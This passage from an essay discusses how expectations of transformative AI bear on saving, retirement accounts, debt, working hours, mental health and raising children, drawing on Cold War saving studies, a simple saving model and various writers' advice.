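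Studies of the Cold War suggest that such fears reduce saving. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used American telephone surveys from 1990 and found that people who feared nuclear war more were less likely to be saving, even after controlling for income, background and psychology. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* compared 20 rich countries in 1981–84 and found that a 10% rise in the share of people who considered a world war likely was associated with a private saving rate 4.1 percentage points lower.

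This evidence is only correlational, and Slemrod (1982), in *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, didn't regard his own earlier tests as conclusive. He thought the fear of nuclear war might also reduce investment in education. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more. No such war came, and anyone who had saved less because they feared one had less to live on.

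*How much money should we be saving for retirement* proposes multiplying normal retirement saving by the chance that transformative AI won't have arrived by retirement. Someone who would normally save 15% of her income and puts that chance at 50% would save 7.5%. The post adds that the right figure may be somewhat higher, based on preliminary calculations.

A standard model of saving, with one period of work and one of retirement, agrees. If savings are useless once AI arrives, the best share of income to save, s, satisfies:

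s / (1 − s) = p^(1/g) × s₀ / (1 − s₀)

Here s₀ is the share she would save if AI were certain not to arrive, p is the chance that it won't arrive before she retires, and g measures how quickly the value she places on an extra dollar falls as she spends more. If doubling her spending halves that value, g is 1 and she should save about 8%. If doubling it cuts the value to a quarter, g is 2 and she should save about 11%. The more she fears being poor in old age, the less a 50% chance of AI should reduce her saving.

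Savings may also be worth more after AI arrives. In the economic model of *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), a household's wealth determines how much AI labour it will control, so people who expect transformative AI save a great deal. Because every household does the same, none ends up with a much bigger share. But everyone in the model has the same expectations. In reality, many people don't expect AI to change much, so someone who saves while they don't might gain a larger share.

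Kaufman argues that American retirement accounts are useful even to people who expect AI soon, because creditors usually can't take the money and savers can withdraw it early in several ways. Zvi says the penalty for early withdrawal is usually 10%, plus income tax, and thinks the tax advantages outweigh it before too many years pass.

How many years the retirement account takes to catch up depends on the saver's tax rate. Suppose she pays 30% income tax and has $100 of salary to save. She can invest $70 after tax in an ordinary account, or the full $100 in a pre-tax retirement account. If she withdraws the $100 right away, she keeps only $60 after income tax and a 10% penalty. With a 7% return, and a 15% tax each year on gains in the ordinary account, the retirement account takes about 16 years to catch up. But if she has lost her job and her tax rate has fallen to 20%, she keeps $70, the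 same as in the ordinary account. If her employer adds $50 to her $100, she comes out ahead even at the 30% rate.

The kind of account matters too. A reader of a later post by jefftk warned that people who expect AI soon could lose out by putting too much into a Roth account, which is funded with after-tax money. The reader preferred a pre-tax account that the saver could convert to a Roth in low-income years.

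Zvi also advises against running up debt in the hope of never repaying it, with an exception for mortgages. Someone who borrows money due in 2033 and means to repay it if the world is still normal has to be ready to do so, which leaves her little extra to spend now.

There is a better case for spending a bit more on things that can't wait. *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* gives the example of a family trip to Italy. The trip would add less in 2040 if life were much richer by then, and it would be impossible if AI had killed the family. One reader replied that he would rather save until he could live on his investments, because he most wanted to buy free time. The retirement post adds that such trips will become cheaper and easier if AI turns out well. But a grandmother of 85 can't wait until 2040, so her family should probably book the trip whatever they think about AI.

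### Working hours, mental health and ordinary life

Working too hard can waste time, even when a near date makes rest seem wasteful. Someone who works 60 hours a week for two years and then can't work for a year has done as much in three years as someone who kept to 40. The longer hours get more done only if AI arrives before the third year ends. Shlegeris had felt exhausted and rushed for much of the previous year, and guessed that this had made him less productive overall. He decided to work like a first-year student, for whom each month is about 2% of the degree, which is enough to matter but leaves time to learn and play.

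Two years later, his colleague thought this advice was still relevant, at least while transformative AI seemed most likely to be more than four years away. Fewer people would now be confident that it is that far off, but even someone who expects it in 2028 can't go without enough sleep until then.

Most of the evidence on mental health comes from personal accounts, so it can't show how common serious distress is. In *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, one person described seeking counselling after their expected date moved about 20 years closer within a few months. They compared it to a terminal diagnosis that few people around them shared, and said antidepressants had helped. They still saved for retirement, but also spent more on everyday life and threw more parties.

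The Londoner who wrote about pensions woke most mornings in early 2023 with a sense of doom. He wondered how much of it came from AI and how much from winter, his anxious temperament and worries about funding. That uncertainty is a good reason to see a doctor rather than assume the forecast explains everything. He also knew a doctoral student who was miserable because nobody in his laboratory took the danger seriously. A year later the student had left and felt much better, though he still thought AI would probably kill him, so loneliness may have troubled him more than the forecast did.

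Todd says he feels less stressed when he has worked out what he can do and is doing his best. The same approach may help people who can find something useful to do, but it could make things worse for someone whom AI safety organisations have repeatedly rejected.

Zvi argues for keeping an ordinary life even if disaster seems likely. A normal future could still happen, and knowing one isn't ready for it is stressful in itself. People who give up ordinary plans also find it harder to admit a mistake and to get on with friends who have kept theirs. Zvi would act on a few long-held wishes sooner, but thinks living only for pleasure feels empty within a year. He recommends having children to almost everyone who wants them, with a possible exception for a handful of people working directly on the problem.

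In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Julia Wise expects the usual path from school to college to career to change a lot during her children's lives. But she notes that it would have been premature in 1750 to stop teaching a child shoemaking because factories were coming, and that many groups have wrongly believed the world was about to end. She doesn't want a mistake about AI or its timing to leave her children unprepared for a fairly normal future. A family loses little by keeping up school and swimming lessons if AI arrives early, but children who missed them would be much worse off if it arrived late.
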